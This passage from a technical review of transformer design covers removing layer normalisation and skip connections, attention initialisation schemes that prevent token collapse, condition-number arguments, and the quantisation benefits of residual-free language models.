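| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

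Removing the layers together worked about as well as removing them one at a time, so the earlier failure probably happened because the change was sudden. The largest model also performed better on the Pile, where its mean loss was 2.53 with the final LN and 2.65 without it, instead of 130.

Kanavalau and colleagues also trained eight-layer models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple stories, gradually removing normalisation after the learning-rate warm-up. The loss was 0.7 to 1.5 percent higher than with RMSNorm when they kept the final normalisation, and 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher when they removed it too. The second range excludes a run at one model size that had an unusually high loss. Merging the remaining scales into the weights made text generation up to 18 percent faster.

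The final normalisation has a separate role, making the word scores independent of the length of the last token vector $h$ when $\varepsilon = 0$. The gradient of the loss then has no component along $h$. Without the final normalisation, all the scores grow in proportion to the length of $h$, so if the correct word already has the highest score, a longer $h$ lowers the loss without changing the prediction. For example, if the correct word scores 1 and the only other word scores 0, doubling $h$ cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Scores did grow rapidly in these models until Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty that holds $h$ near a fixed length.

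Ahn and colleagues' small linear model also lacks LN, but it can't reproduce this effect because its squared-error loss penalises outputs that are too large. A theory that leaves out LN may therefore describe a trained language model fairly well but miss part of how it learns. GPT-2 learned with LN in place, and the story models started with RMSNorm, so these experiments show that a trained model can do without normalisation, but not that it could have learned equally well without it from the beginning.

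### Attention that doesn't collapse

When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained models, the tokens collapsed, so later researchers have trained networks without them from the start. In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues found that attention in vision transformers fails to train without its skip connection, while the other parts still perform well, though not optimally, without theirs. Language models have the same problem. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, He, Martens and colleagues (2023) trained a 36-block model with layer normalisation but no skip connections, and its training loss stalled at about 7.5.

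He and colleagues solved this by choosing the initial attention matrices so that the tokens can't collapse. Without skip connections and MLPs, the attention matrices of successive layers are multiplied together. If layer $l$ has $A_l = L_lL_{l-1}^{-1}$, with $L_0$ the identity, then neighbouring factors cancel and the product is $L_l$. For tokens that start at right angles with equal lengths, and value weights that only rotate, the cosines between tokens after layer $l$ are the entries of $L_lL_l^\top$, so one can choose the cosines at each depth and calculate the attention matrices from them.

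The simpler of their two schemes gives every pair of tokens the same cosine similarity, which rises to 0.8 at the last block. In the more successful one, the cosine between tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ is $e^{-\gamma_l|i-j|}$, with $\gamma_l$ falling to 0.005 at the last block. There, neighbouring tokens have a cosine of 0.995, and tokens 500 positions apart have a cosine of 0.08. In both schemes the cosines have to rise with depth because attention weights can't be negative.

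Suppose two tokens with a causal mask should have a cosine similarity of 0.5 after the first block and 0.8 after the second. The second token's attention weights on the first token and itself must then be 0.50 and 0.87 in the first block, and 0.45 and 0.69 in the second. These weights sum to 1.37 and 1.15, but softmax weights sum to 1, so He and colleagues multiply each position's softmax output by a fixed factor. They set the proportions by adding fixed numbers to the attention scores and initialising the query weights to zero.

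The added numbers are also why Dong and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. In the theorem, tokens attend more alike as they become similar, but here two identical tokens at different positions still attend differently. The last block's cosines also stay the same however many blocks the network has.

The new attention made skipless models trainable without LN, but slowly. On C4, a large collection of web text, a 32-block model took about five times as many steps as a standard transformer to reach the same training loss. Deeper models needed especially long training, as these losses on WikiText-103 show:

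| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

Preventing collapse in attention isn't sufficient, because models with a sigmoid activation in their MLPs still stalled at about 7.4.

When He and colleagues restored skip connections in weighted form, the same attention mechanism let them train without normalisation from the first step. After 50,000 steps on C4, perplexity was 24.7, the same as a standard Pre-LN model's. Adding LN lowered it to 24.0. Normalisation is therefore not strictly necessary even at the start of training, if attention and initialisation replace enough of its effects.

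### Simpler blocks and better initialisation

He and Hofmann (2023) report that they removed skip connections, value and projection weights and normalisation layers from transformer blocks without slowing learning per training step (*Simplifying Transformer Blocks*). Their simplified models process training data 16 percent faster and have 15 percent fewer parameters. Theory helped to motivate the changes, but He and Hofmann acknowledge that it would not have led to the new block on its own. The theory describes networks at initialisation and can't explain why skip connections speed up training.

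Whether a model counts as skipless can also depend on the definition. Another method from He and colleagues replaces the attention matrix $A$ with $\alpha I + \beta A$, where $\alpha$ starts at 1 and $\beta$ at 0. Each token then keeps a copy of its own value vector, which they note can be seen as a skip connection around the value computation. If the value and output matrices are the identity, the term $\alpha I$ is an ordinary skip connection. The simplified block uses a related form of attention, so its success doesn't show that averaging with $A$ alone would work without a skip connection.

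*Cutting the Skip* changes only the initial weights, not the attention formula. Its explanation is based on the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. When this ratio is large, some changes to the weights affect the output far more than others, which slows learning. The two-token attention matrix with rows $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$ has singular values 1 and 0.2, so its condition number is 5. Over 12 identical layers this becomes 244 million. A skip connection adds 1 to both singular values, which lowers the ratio to 1.67 per layer and about 460 over 12 layers. Attention with rows $(0.95,0.05)$ and $(0.05,0.95)$ has an even lower ratio without a skip, 1.11 per layer and 3.5 over 12 layers.

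The method therefore initialises the model so that each token attends mainly to itself and the product of the value and output matrices only rotates and rescales its input. Vision transformers without skip connections trained as fast as standard ones and reached comparable accuracy in image classification. This required a second-order optimiser, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its gradient. *Cutting the Skip* reports that, after training without labels, the models without skip connections outperformed standard ones on tasks that label every part of an image.

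*Orthogonal Self-Attention* replaces the softmax attention matrix with an orthogonal matrix, whose condition number is always 1. Such a matrix can't shrink the differences between tokens, but attention no longer computes an average. The method applies only to models without a causal mask.

### Residual-free language models in 2026

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, extended skipless training to language models with 24 layers. They kept the normalisation, and a lemma about variance explains why. Let $q_\ell$ be the variance of a token's entries after sublayer $\ell$, and suppose there is no normalisation. If the random weight matrices preserve variance, a sublayer's output has variance $cq_\ell$, where $c$ depends on the activation function. Without a skip connection,

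$$q_{\ell+1} = c\,q_\ell, \qquad c < 1 .$$

With a skip connection, the variances of the input and the output add if the two are nearly uncorrelated:

$$q_{\ell+1} = (1+c)\,q_\ell .$$

A ReLU sets the negative half of its inputs to zero, so $c = 1/2$. Over the 48 sublayers of a 24-layer network, the variance would shrink by a factor of about $4\times10^{-15}$ without skip connections and grow by a factor of about $3\times10^{8}$ with them.

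Doubling the variance of the weights easily corrects the decay. It gives $c = 1$ for a ReLU, so the entries keep their size without normalisation. With skip connections, the same change would double the variance at every sublayer. The lemma also concerns only the size of the tokens, which can shrink without changing the angles between them. Normalisation restores the size but doesn't undo a collapse in direction, which is why the 36-block model stalled even with LN.

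Ji and colleagues trained their models with orthogonal initial weights, a second-order optimiser called KL Shampoo, and an inverse temperature that falls with depth. They were mainly interested in quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A single extreme value makes this difficult. If the entries range from −100 to 100, six bits allow steps of about 3, so an entry of 1 rounds to zero. Skip connections pass extreme values on unchanged, while a dense orthogonal matrix spreads them over many coordinates.

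The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on eight multiple-choice tasks. Both quantised versions use 8-bit weights.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit activations | 6-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With skips, AdamW | 44.9 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| With skips, KL Shampoo | 45.2 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Without skips, KL Shampoo | 43.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 |

The skipless model's 1.7-point drop in accuracy at 16 bits is about a sixth of the better standard model's margin over random guessing, which would score about 35 percent. The skipless model also trained more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second against 4.77 for the standard model with AdamW. A faster optimiser, Muon, raised its speed to 4.60 steps per second but ended with a higher loss.

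### Results that depended on scale

Several of these methods worked on small models but failed on larger ones. An early version of Baroni and colleagues' procedure, without the extra loss term, removed LN from GPT-2 Small but not from the larger models. Even the final procedure needed considerable retuning for the two largest models. Ji and colleagues report that the initialisation from *Cutting the Skip* works poorly beyond about 12 layers, and their own 24-layer models also needed temperature scaling to train well.

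Researchers have tested only one of these changes, the tanh replacement, on models with tens of billions of parameters, and it keeps both the skip connections and a squashing function. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models from scratch only up to 30 million parameters, and warn that they haven't tested the extreme activations found in large language models. GPT-2 XL's failures on the Pile suggest that such activations are a particular risk for a fixed divisor.
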